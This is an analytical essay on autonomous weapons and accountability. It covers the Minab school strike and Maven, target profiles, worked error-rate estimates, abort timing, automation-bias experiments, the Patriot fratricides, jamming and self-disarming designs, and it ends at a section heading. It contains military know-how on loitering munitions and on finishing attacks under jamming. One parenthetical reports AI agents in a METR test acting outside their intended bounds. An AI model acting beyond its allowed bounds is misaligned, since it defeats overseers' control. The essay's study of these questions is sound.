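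The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 a wall separated it from the base, and satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Planners later had very little time to choose targets for an opening assault that hit more than 1,000 in a day. They used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled software, to cut work that used to take hours down to minutes, and some staff expected it to flag stale information. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site.

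In September a UN fact-finding mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the missiles hit their intended building. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the Americans had known of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The White House dismissed the report.

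Some lawyers who strongly criticize the war also doubt this finding. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) calls the attack on Iran an act of aggression but finds the mission's reasoning about war crimes unconvincing. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case. Bo and colleagues point out that the war crime the mission found, launching an indiscriminate attack, has no agreed international definition. Gaeta's reading of the Rome Statute suggests that the International Criminal Court could not try this crime on these facts.

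Somebody in the American military had noticed the changes at the site, and somebody else approved the strike. To convict a person of a crime based on recklessness, a court would need to find that the same person knew of the risk and went ahead. Knowledge spread across an organisation may be enough to show that a state failed to take precautions, but it is much weaker evidence against any individual. Lawfare, an American legal publication, published an argument for looking higher up, at whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection had helped to make the attack possible.

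Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command, and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold it until at least after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion, which gives the Pentagon a reason to keep saying the investigation is incomplete. As of 22 November, it had still not explained the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

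The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike on the school. Nobody is publicly known to have been disciplined or tried, and no payments to the families are on public record. Some of the families have sued for damages in Tehran. A judge heard the case in November with no American present and has not yet given a verdict, according to the Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), citing Iranian state media, reports that Iran says it has also begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries and may go to the International Criminal Court. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member of that court, so Iran would first have to accept its jurisdiction, and prosecutors could then examine Iran's conduct too.

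A pupil's father has joined other plaintiffs in a separate American lawsuit, asking a court to rule that the president started the war unconstitutionally (Common Dreams, *Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault Unconstitutional*). Even if they win, the court will not have decided who was at fault for hitting the school.

### Does blame fall on the nearest operator?

Elish's "moral crumple zone" is named after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, official accounts stressed the operators' errors, but a light on their panel had made a valve appear closed when it was stuck open.

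The conviction of the Tesla driver fits this claim fairly well. The three strikes fit it less well, judged by official punishment rather than press coverage. The military lightly disciplined people at several levels after Kunduz and punished nobody after Kabul. As far as anyone outside the Pentagon knows, it has punished nobody after Minab either. In these cases little official blame seems to have fallen on anyone, including the nearest person. An army has reasons to protect its operators that don't apply to a car company and its customers.

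Minab gives some support to the other half of Elish's claim, that the technology escapes blame. Palantir told reporters that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That may accurately describe its contract, but some staff using Maven believed the software did check the data, and someone should have told them otherwise. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. If the Pentagon eventually punishes someone, it will matter whether it chooses the junior staff who trusted the software or the officials who shortened the planning and cut the reviews.

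### When nobody approves the target

People selected or approved the targets in all three strikes, which suggests that having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that someone will answer for a mistake. The human pilot in Sparrow's example would face a war crimes charge for deliberately killing surrendering soldiers. But when people kill civilians by mistake, a trial already seems unlikely, and replacing them with software might not make it much less likely.

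We can't infer from three notorious American strikes how often armies punish mistakes, what other armies do, or whether autonomous drones would make more mistakes. But some of the causes could easily recur. An autonomous drone might receive a search area drawn from an outdated database, as the planners did in Minab, or lose its link, as the crew did over Kunduz. Gaeta cites Paul Scharre's warning that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be in every identical one, so an army could repeat the same mistake many times before anyone noticed.

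An autonomous drone's digital logs might help investigators, although Bo and colleagues warn that this evidence could be hard to assess because AI is opaque. But there was no shortage of records at Kunduz or Minab. A complete log of the strike on the lorry would do little for the driver's family if the army that launched the drone also decided who could read it.

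## How much the launch decision settles

The four views first disagree over whether the officer chose the drone's targets. The officer had set an area of 20 square kilometres, a period of half an hour and a description of a rocket launcher, and the drone then hit a lorry. Those who think this amounted to choosing the targets will judge the strike much like a shell that landed in the wrong place. Others will think the officer only started a search, and will see a gap between the order and the driver's death because no person picked the lorry.

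### Choosing a kind of target

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) contrasts weapons that apply force at a place and time the commander has chosen with weapons that apply force to whatever matches a target profile. A target profile is a pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack, such as a shape, a heat signature or a radar signal.

Lawyers disagree about whether choosing a type of target is specific enough. The laws of war require attackers to aim at a "specific military objective", which lawyers have traditionally taken to mean one person or object. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) reports on a workshop where 27 legal experts discussed the phrase. Some thought it could cover a class of targets, such as tanks. Others pointed to the rule against treating several separate targets in a town as one. The United States has argued that commanders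 may use a weapon to attack specific targets they did not know of when they activated it.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) accepts that users will probably not know what will trigger a strike, but concludes that they must therefore assess more before launch. It treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, since nobody can assess the strike after that. Before take-off, the officer would have to be satisfied that every strike the drone might make, anywhere in the area and at any time in the half-hour, would be lawful. The ICRC thinks an officer can do this only if strict limits leave few possible outcomes.

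Before launch, an officer can know the map, the weather forecast, how many vehicles used the road last week and how often the software made mistakes in tests, but not which vehicles will turn up. The search area and the time limit reduce how many vehicles the drone encounters, but only the target description can protect the civilian vehicles among them, and only if the drone identifies them correctly.

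### Radar signals and camera images

A good target description fits legitimate targets and very little else. Harpy's comes fairly close, because the weapon homes in on radar signals, which lorries do not emit. The ICRC also counts military radars, like tanks and warships, as military "by nature", so their status rarely depends on who is using them. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) argues that operators are more likely to understand what might set off defensive weapons that fire at incoming missiles, because the target profiles of these weapons are simple and fixed.

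Even so, launching a Harpy does not settle which radar it will attack. According to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016), the original model can fly for six hours at up to 185 kilometres per hour, and a newer one for nine. A radar on the roof of a block of flats may give the same signal as one in an empty field. In the lorry case, a Harpy near the border would have ignored the lorry but might have attacked one of the neutral country's air-defence radars.

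A camera-guided drone identifies targets by their appearance, and many civilian vehicles look like military ones. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks taken over by soldiers could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Better cameras would not fully solve this, because a civilian truck that an army borrows to carry troops is a legitimate target only while the army is using it, and it looks much the same afterwards.

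Armed forces have mostly been cautious about weapons that search a wide area and attack by themselves. In 2014 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found only one such loitering weapon in use, Harpy, although the technology was decades old (CNAS (2014)). Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that manufacturers advertised most of them as needing an operator's approval to strike. They add that it is unclear whether anyone has used even Harpy in its autonomous mode. But autonomous and operator-approved targeting are now available in one drone. IAI sells a Mini Harpy with both a radar seeker and a camera, and advertises it as both fully autonomous and having a "man in the loop".

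### The risk in a single launch

The officer in the lorry case could have estimated beforehand how many civilian vehicles the drone would detect. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, so 10 are in the search area when the drone arrives. If another 30 enter per hour, 15 more will enter in half an hour, and the drone will detect 25 in total.

If the drone has a 1% chance of mistaking each of the 25 vehicles for a rocket launcher, it will make 0.25 mistakes on average. The chance that it makes at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. With a 10-minute limit, only 5 more vehicles arrive, so the drone sees 15 and the chance of at least one mistake falls to about 14%.

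| Launch | Civilian vehicles seen | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | 25 | 22% |
| 10-minute limit | 15 | 14% |
| Half the area, with half the arrivals | 12.5 on average | 12% |
| Better software, with a 0.2% chance per vehicle | 25 | 5% |

Cutting the search time by two-thirds reduces the risk by only about a third, because the 10 vehicles present at the start are still there. The shorter search also makes the drone less likely to find a rocket launcher.

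This highly simplified calculation assumes that the drone sees every vehicle exactly once, even in 10 minutes, and that its mistakes are independent of each other. It also gives every vehicle the same 1% chance of a mistake. In reality, a small car might be almost safe while a lorry carrying pipes is in serious danger, and an officer who knew this could avoid the hours when pipe lorries use the road.

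The drone can also attack only once, and it may hit a real rocket launcher first. Suppose one of the 26 vehicles in the area is a launcher, the drone is certain to recognise it, and the launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in the order in which the drone sees the vehicles. The chance of hitting a civilian vehicle then falls from 22% to about 12%. If there is no launcher, any strike is a mistake. Forces can launch Harpy without knowing where the target is, but doing the same with a camera-guided drone would be much more dangerous.

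### A hundred launches

Suppose the army makes 100 such launches over areas that turn out to contain no rocket launchers. It should expect to hit about 22 civilian vehicles. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of hitting none is about one in 80 billion. Yet nobody can predict which vehicles the drones will hit, or on which flights.

On the first view, people are clearly responsible for these strikes. Someone chose the software, accepted its error rate and ordered the launches. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute much of a machine's unpredictability to people not knowing what it will encounter. Here, people launched the drones knowing that they didn't know this.

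A defender of the responsibility gap could reply that all 100 officers took the same risk and 22 were unlucky. This is a reasonable defence of an officer who launched once and had a 78% chance of harming no one. It is much less convincing for a general who ordered the whole series and could be practically certain that drones would hit civilians.

The general can't be excused just because no one knew who the victims would be. Someone who sells a thousand bottles of water, knowing that one is poisoned, is to blame for the death even though they couldn't have known who would drink it. But few of us would call a government a killer for raising a speed limit, even though it can predict roughly how many more people will die. Whether the general is more like the seller or the government depends on how important the launches were and whether the army could have made them safer, for example by setting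 a 10-minute limit.

People who think responsibility depends on control have to decide what the army needed to control. It had a good deal of control over the number of mistakes, because it could change the area, the time limit and the software, but almost no control over who would suffer them. Under the Dutch advisers' "wider loop", this could count as enough control if the planners had estimated the harm and had good reason to accept it. Anyone who thinks a person must be able to step in would disagree.

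Legally, the figures matter partly as evidence of what people knew. The ICRC considers a very similar case, in which someone activates a weapon against a type of military vehicle although civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, and calls this an indiscriminate attack. On that reading, even the first launch would be hard to defend with a 22% chance of a mistake, and by the hundredth nobody in charge could claim that mistakes were unexpected. The state would be responsible for the strikes, but convicting the general or any of the officers would still require proof of a guilty state of mind.

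### Whether the limits hold in software that learns

So far we have assumed that the drone stays within its limits. Johnson and Verdicchio claim that such limits hold even for machines that learn. This is mostly right for area and time, since ordinary code can compare the drone's position with a map and the drone can't fly without fuel. But a camera-guided drone's software learns its target description. The designers may have labelled thousands of images "rocket launcher", but the drone's targets in flight are limited by whatever pattern the software learned to associate with that label.

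Some weapons could keep learning after launch. The ICRC thinks that if this lets a weapon apply force in ways its user could not foresee, the weapon is probably indiscriminate by nature. At the workshop that Bruun and her colleagues describe, several experts agreed, but a few replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if the army tested it properly first. Bode and Watts want states to ban machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions altogether.

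Even software that has stopped learning can fail when conditions differ from those in its training images. Published tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the size of this problem varies widely. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists lighting, camera angle, road layout and types of vehicle among the changes that make software worse at finding vehicles from the air. The researchers used AI-generated images to adapt such software to new places, and it scored 4–23% higher on a standard accuracy measure than software trained only on the original place. So engineers can recover some of the lost accuracy if they know where the drone is going.

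Software can also fail fairly safely. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) tested a program on 311 roadside images from outside its training data. Its score for minivans fell from 0.91 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect, almost entirely because it left 25% of them unclassified, up from 2.4%. Its scores for cars, pickups and SUVs stayed at 0.90 or above. A drone that failed this way would hold its fire when it could not classify a target. But the images showed ordinary traffic, and an enemy will try to hide or disguise its vehicles.

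*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports much worse results for software for detecting flying drones in thermal images. At the chosen confidence setting, the software missed more than half of the drones even in images from its training dataset, and at least 60% in images from other datasets.

Vehicles on the ground may be easier or harder to detect, but a one-way drone that overlooks a rocket launcher also endangers civilians, because it keeps searching among civilian traffic. If each of the 100 areas contained one rocket launcher and the drones recognised all of them, the army would expect to hit 88 rocket launchers and 12 civilian vehicles. If the drones recognised only half, it would expect to hit 44 rocket launchers and 17 civilian vehicles.

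The officer most needs to know how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one in war, and these tests did not measure that. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) comes closer, since it tested publicly available models on new military imagery that included small and partly hidden objects. But the researchers grouped tanks, military trucks, cars and buses into one "vehicle" class, so even a perfect score would not show that the software could tell a lorry from a rocket launcher. The strike in Zaporizhzhia shows that such attacks can go wrong in the field, but one strike isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

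This uncertainty greatly affects the launch decision. Suppose the 1% figure came from tests in summer daylight and the true rate on a winter evening is 5%. If there is no rocket launcher in the area, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle in that half-hour is then about 72%. The officer would have followed the same procedure and set the same limits, but badly misjudged the risk.

Designers can try to make the drone notice when it is out of its depth. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares ways of detecting that new images differ from the training images, and considers how long detection takes. An attack drone could use such a warning to hold its fire, provided that the warning came before the attack. (Other kinds of AI can break their limits too: in August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents in a test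 had acted outside their intended bounds.)

### Can people do the judging beforehand?

If nobody can judge each target during the flight, perhaps designers and planners can do so earlier. According to Bruun and her colleagues, the United States and Britain have argued that people can exercise judgement well in advance if the technology and circumstances allow.

There is a good case for this. Planners have time to consult lawyers, count traffic, work out a figure like 22% and decide that it is too high. A soldier with a blurred picture and two seconds to react can't do any of that. Engineers also make a judgement about civilians when they set the confidence level at which the software attacks, and they can test the results many times before anyone is in danger.

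A judgement made at launch may no longer apply when the drone attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, accept that planning can settle an attack on a target people already know about and have located. They think it is largely unhelpful for targets the weapon has to find for itself, especially when it loiters, because the conditions that justified the launch may change before it finds anything. A road that was empty at take-off may be full of refugees 20 minutes later. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* goes further, arguing that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use.

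Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, discusses a more extreme case, in which agents built on language models combine battlefield intelligence and help to manage operations. Davidovic argues that the judgement people exercise when they design and test such agents may not be enough, because it can be too far removed from the outcome to serve its purpose. Davidovic proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgement must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened.

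The strike on the lorry partly meets this standard. The officer's decision explains why the drone attacked something that looked like a rocket launcher, and why it did so in that area during that half-hour. To explain why it attacked a lorry, we would have to look at how the software learned to recognise rocket launchers. Davidovic's agents are further removed from human judgement because they set their own sub-goals and change them as the situation changes, while the drone kept the target description and time limit that people had set.

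Johnson and Noorman's condition for delegating a task is that people must be indifferent to how the machine's behaviour varies. This helps to show how much a launch settles. An officer who sends Harpy against an enemy air-defence network, far from any town or border, may not mind which radar it hits. In that case, choosing the kind of target is very close to choosing the targets. The officer at the border cared a great deal whether the target was a rocket launcher or a lorry, but left the software to tell them apart. That officer chose to risk hitting some civilian vehicle, though not that particular lorry, and can fairly be asked to justify the risk.

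Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to approve the attack even when people have already chosen and located the target during planning. That person would first confirm that nothing has changed in a way that would make the attack unlawful. For a drone in flight, this requires a working link and someone with enough time to check.

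## Whether the person watching can still stop the strike

If the soldier in the lorry case really could have stopped the strike by ordering the drone to abort, people had some control over the drone until just before it hit, and the soldier may be to blame for not using that control. If the abort button was useless in practice, human responsibility depends entirely on what people decided before launch.

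### How long an abort takes

For an abort to work, the picture has to reach the soldier's screen, and the soldier has to notice that the drone has picked a target, judge that it is the wrong one, and send the order. Then the drone has to obey. If any of these steps fails or comes too late, the drone hits the lorry.

Suppose the whole sequence takes 10 seconds: one for the picture to arrive, three to notice, four to judge, one to send the order and one for the drone to respond. These figures are only assumptions. Four seconds is little time to work out whether the tubes on a lorry are pipes.

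At 150 km/h a drone covers about 42 metres per second. If it picks its target from 500 metres away, it hits 12 seconds later, which leaves the soldier two seconds to spare. From 200 metres it hits in under five seconds, when the soldier has barely begun to judge the target.

| Distance at which the drone picks its target | Time to impact at 150 km/h | Time to impact at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 24 seconds | 60 seconds |
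| 500 m | 12 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 200 m | 4.8 seconds | 12 seconds |

The faster drone has to pick its target from at least 417 metres away to give the person watching 10 seconds to stop the strike. Even then, the abort order takes effect very late. A winged drone banking at 60 degrees moves only about eight metres sideways in its last second, so the order would have to disarm the warhead as well as turn the drone away.

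Designers could give the soldier more time to stop the strike by making the drone fly one full circle after it picks a target. In a steep turn, that would add about 15 seconds. The army might object that a real rocket launcher could drive off in that time, or that its crew could shoot the drone down. That may be a good reason to leave out the circle, but people would still have decided how many seconds the soldier gets.

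### One soldier, several drones

Suppose the soldier watches four drones, looking at each screen for three seconds in turn. When one of the drones picks a target from 500 metres away, the soldier has only those two spare seconds to get to the right screen. The soldier has a 3 in 12 chance of already looking at it and a 2 in 12 chance of reaching it within two seconds, and so will be in time in about 42% of cases. With two drones the figure is 83%, and with eight it is 21%.

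An alarm that sounded whenever a drone picked a target would save the soldier from searching the screens. But noticing, judging and sending the order to stop still take eight seconds of the soldier's attention. If another drone picks a target less than six seconds after the first, the soldier can't stop both.

The soldier also has to stay alert through a long flight in which very little happens. Twelve seconds is less than 1% of a half-hour search. Most of the drone's choices may be correct. In the most favourable version of the earlier 100-launch example, 88 strikes hit a rocket launcher. A soldier who has watched several correct strikes in a row has some reason to trust the next one.

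### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot on and off since the 1970s, describes how the system works and what went wrong. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, much like the future systems that the new American targeting doctrine describes.

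On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many causes:

- The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed without its crew knowing.
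- The battery did not have the codes for another way of identifying it.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air.
- The computer's criteria for a radar-homing missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just Iraq's.

The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They had 60 seconds, compared with 10 in the lorry example, but their training discouraged them from using that time to question the computer.

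Commanders then wanted another check before any more shots, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. This precaution led to the other shootdown. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found an American F-18 instead and destroyed it.

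Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for not doing so. That recommendation fits Elish's "moral crumple zone" better than the aftermath of Kunduz or Kabul does. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. He thought the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley had already traced the problem to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not include this information. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Ding blames a development process in which soldiers tried out the software only when it was too late to change much. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings.

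The setting also made mistakes likely. American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that war: nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that those nine missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 for each missile. With so many chances for a mistake, even a very rare fault will probably kill someone. A drone searching for one rocket launcher in civilian traffic has the same problem on a smaller scale.

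The board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force had already gone further after the F-18 was lost, and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get authorisation before a ballistic missile lands. No more missiles came, so nobody found out whether the delay would have let one through.

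Hawley concluded that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that when something goes wrong, they need time to work out what is happening. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Mistakes like these continued after 2003. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, an American warship shot down one of the Navy's own jets over the Red Sea in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile.

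### Do people go along with the machine?

Accidents can't show how often people accept a machine's mistakes, because the mistakes people catch rarely make the news. Researchers have therefore tried to measure "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had volunteers play someone deciding on drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, the volunteers saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which mark it had carried. A robot then gave an answer, which was actually random, and the volunteers could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile.

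The first experiment had 135 participants, and the second, which was online, had 423. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second, even though the robot had told them it could be wrong. They had initially identified 72.1% and 65.0% of the images correctly, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3% when the robot disagreed.

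These results are alarming, but the task was designed to leave people unsure of what they had seen, and the volunteers were not soldiers. Volunteers were more likely to keep their first answer if they felt confident in it, or if they had identified civilians rather than enemies. A soldier with a clear picture of an ordinary lorry might therefore do better than they did. A soldier with a blurred picture is closer to their position, and is worse off in one respect, because the volunteers made up their own minds before they heard from the robot, while the soldier may first look closely at the lorry because the drone has already labelled it a rocket launcher.

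*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) found a smaller effect in a much larger study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, some of it wrong. About 20% of the people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after receiving its advice. The share was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people too trusting. But these figures include people who switched after correct advice, so they don't directly measure mistakes.

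In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated young people who had taken the same test in the earlier study. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Among only those rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

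The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they heard that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, but this made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they can't prove it. The civilians also took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. If soldiers with an abort button rejected correct advice this often, they would call off many attacks on real rocket launchers. Their army might then tell them to trust the drone more, which is roughly what the US Army had told its Patriot crews.

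Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, were also wary of a robot's moral advice, and none of those who received it mentioned following it blindly. This is weaker evidence, because people may not realise how much advice affects them.

None of these experiments tested the mistake that the soldier in the lorry case is most likely to make, which is failing to notice that a decision is needed. The participants had to give an answer in every round, but the soldier has to notice unprompted, perhaps after 25 minutes of looking at empty fields. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure failures to act. The cadets' results are encouraging about how trained people judge a machine's advice, but they provide little evidence about whether a soldier would notice in time.

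Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that a person can have meaningful control over an autonomous weapon, because it works too fast and shapes what its operator sees and considers. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental". The cadets' results suggest that these doubts are too pessimistic about people who have a clear picture and a few seconds to think, but the doubts seem about right for a soldier with eight screens.

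### What a person can add

The best-known argument for keeping someone on watch comes from 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre and its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

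The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* uses this incident to argue that autonomous weapons should let people step back in. Petrov knew something about how wars start that the computer could not take into account. A soldier watching a drone could contribute similar knowledge, for example that a local firm delivers pipes along the border road every morning.

But Petrov had minutes, and he could check the warning against radar. Also, the Soviet Union would launch its missiles only if people passed the warning on and someone ordered an attack, whereas the lorry drone attacks unless someone intervenes. The driver therefore dies if the soldier freezes. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the drone to need the soldier's approval, in which case freezing would only let a possible rocket launcher get away.

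People can also make things worse by stepping in. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

The Lieber Institute's article argues that armies should hold people responsible for unjustified interventions, but not for reasonable ones that turn out badly. This is fair in principle, but it could discourage soldiers from pressing the abort button. A soldier who wrongly aborts an attack will have to explain why the rocket launcher escaped, while one who does nothing can say that the drone chose the target and there was no time. An army that wants its soldiers to use the button should probably forgive mistaken aborts more readily than failures to look.

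### Abort orders and jamming

Like Harop, many loitering munitions let operators call off an attack. The American company AeroVironment has long advertised a "wave-off" command that sends its Switchblade drone back to circling so the operator can choose another target. Ukraine's Litavr, which attacks other drones, can lock on to a target up to 2 kilometres away and fly at it unaided, but its pilot can still control the thrust or detonate it remotely.

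All of these commands need a radio link, and the enemy is most likely to break the link near the target. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer stands next to the target. The jammer's signal at the drone is 400 times stronger than the operator's when the drone is 500 metres from the target, and 2,500 times stronger at 200 metres. The drone may also drop behind trees or buildings that block the operator's signal.

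A jammer affects the receivers near it, so one beside the target lorry mainly stops the drone from receiving orders. It may not stop the drone's pictures from reaching the soldier operating it from 10 kilometres away. The soldier could therefore see the lorry clearly but be unable to call off the strike.

Ukrainian forces get around this problem with software that can take over for the last several hundred metres, lock on to a vehicle or a person, and continue the attack under heavy jamming, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*. Trench Art, a military news site, reports that small quadcopters began to get such guidance on a large scale in 2025, and that winged drones that strike further behind the front followed in 2026. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes other software that helps drones find their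 way by recognising landmarks.

With the TFL-1, a widely reported Ukrainian device, a person chooses the target and the software continues the attack if the link fails, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. The operator then can't abort the strike, but only for a few seconds and on a target they chose. This is not so different from firing a shell. A child could still run into the road in those seconds, but the software doesn't have to tell a lorry from a rocket launcher. Bode cites reports that Ukraine has also used loitering munitions that attack without human approval in the last stage.

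Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* reports that Russia's V2U, a small drone that appeared at the front in spring 2025, can navigate and attack without any link to an operator. It flies for up to an hour at 60 km/h and carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead that can destroy a vehicle. Even with a link, an operator would have 30 seconds to stop an attack from 500 metres away at that speed. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* says the only defences are to shoot the drone down or hide from it. However, the Ukrainian experts cited by RBC-Ukraine describe its navigation as only partly autonomous.

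Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person connected to the drone because jammers can't affect it. But the Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool now costs around $2,500, up from around $300, while an ordinary radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. RBC-Ukraine puts the price of a TFL-1, which lets software finish the attack, at $50 to $100, so the cable for a long flight costs at least 25 times as much. A cable could also snag or break, so an army short of money has little reason to choose it.

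### Making the weapon harmless without an order

Designers can build a weapon to become harmless on its own when nobody can recall it. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless if they miss.

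The convention does not require anyone to watch the mine or be able to call it back. Instead, it limits how long the danger lasts after people lose control. It also had a large loophole, because countries without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible".

Applying the one-hour limit on drifting mines to drones would do little to restrain them. The lorry drone searches for only 30 minutes, so it would already comply. A mine in a 2 km/h current drifts two kilometres in an hour, while a drone flying at 150 km/h covers that distance in 48 seconds.

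A closer equivalent would be to make the drone disarm itself and ditch within a few seconds of losing its link. This would have protected the driver if the link had failed before the attack, but it would also let the enemy defeat the drone with a jammer, which the Ukrainian and Russian designs are meant to prevent. Armies at war are unlikely to accept such a rule everywhere.

They could more easily accept a narrower one. The drone could carry on without a link deep inside enemy territory, but near a neutral border it would disarm itself whenever it lost the link or could no longer reliably determine its position. The army would lose some drones and miss some rocket launchers near the border. If it found those losses and misses unacceptable, it would be choosing to put people like the driver at risk, and it could not fairly blame the soldier at the screen for failing to stop a drone that no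 longer received orders.

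## What makes a drone strike an act of war

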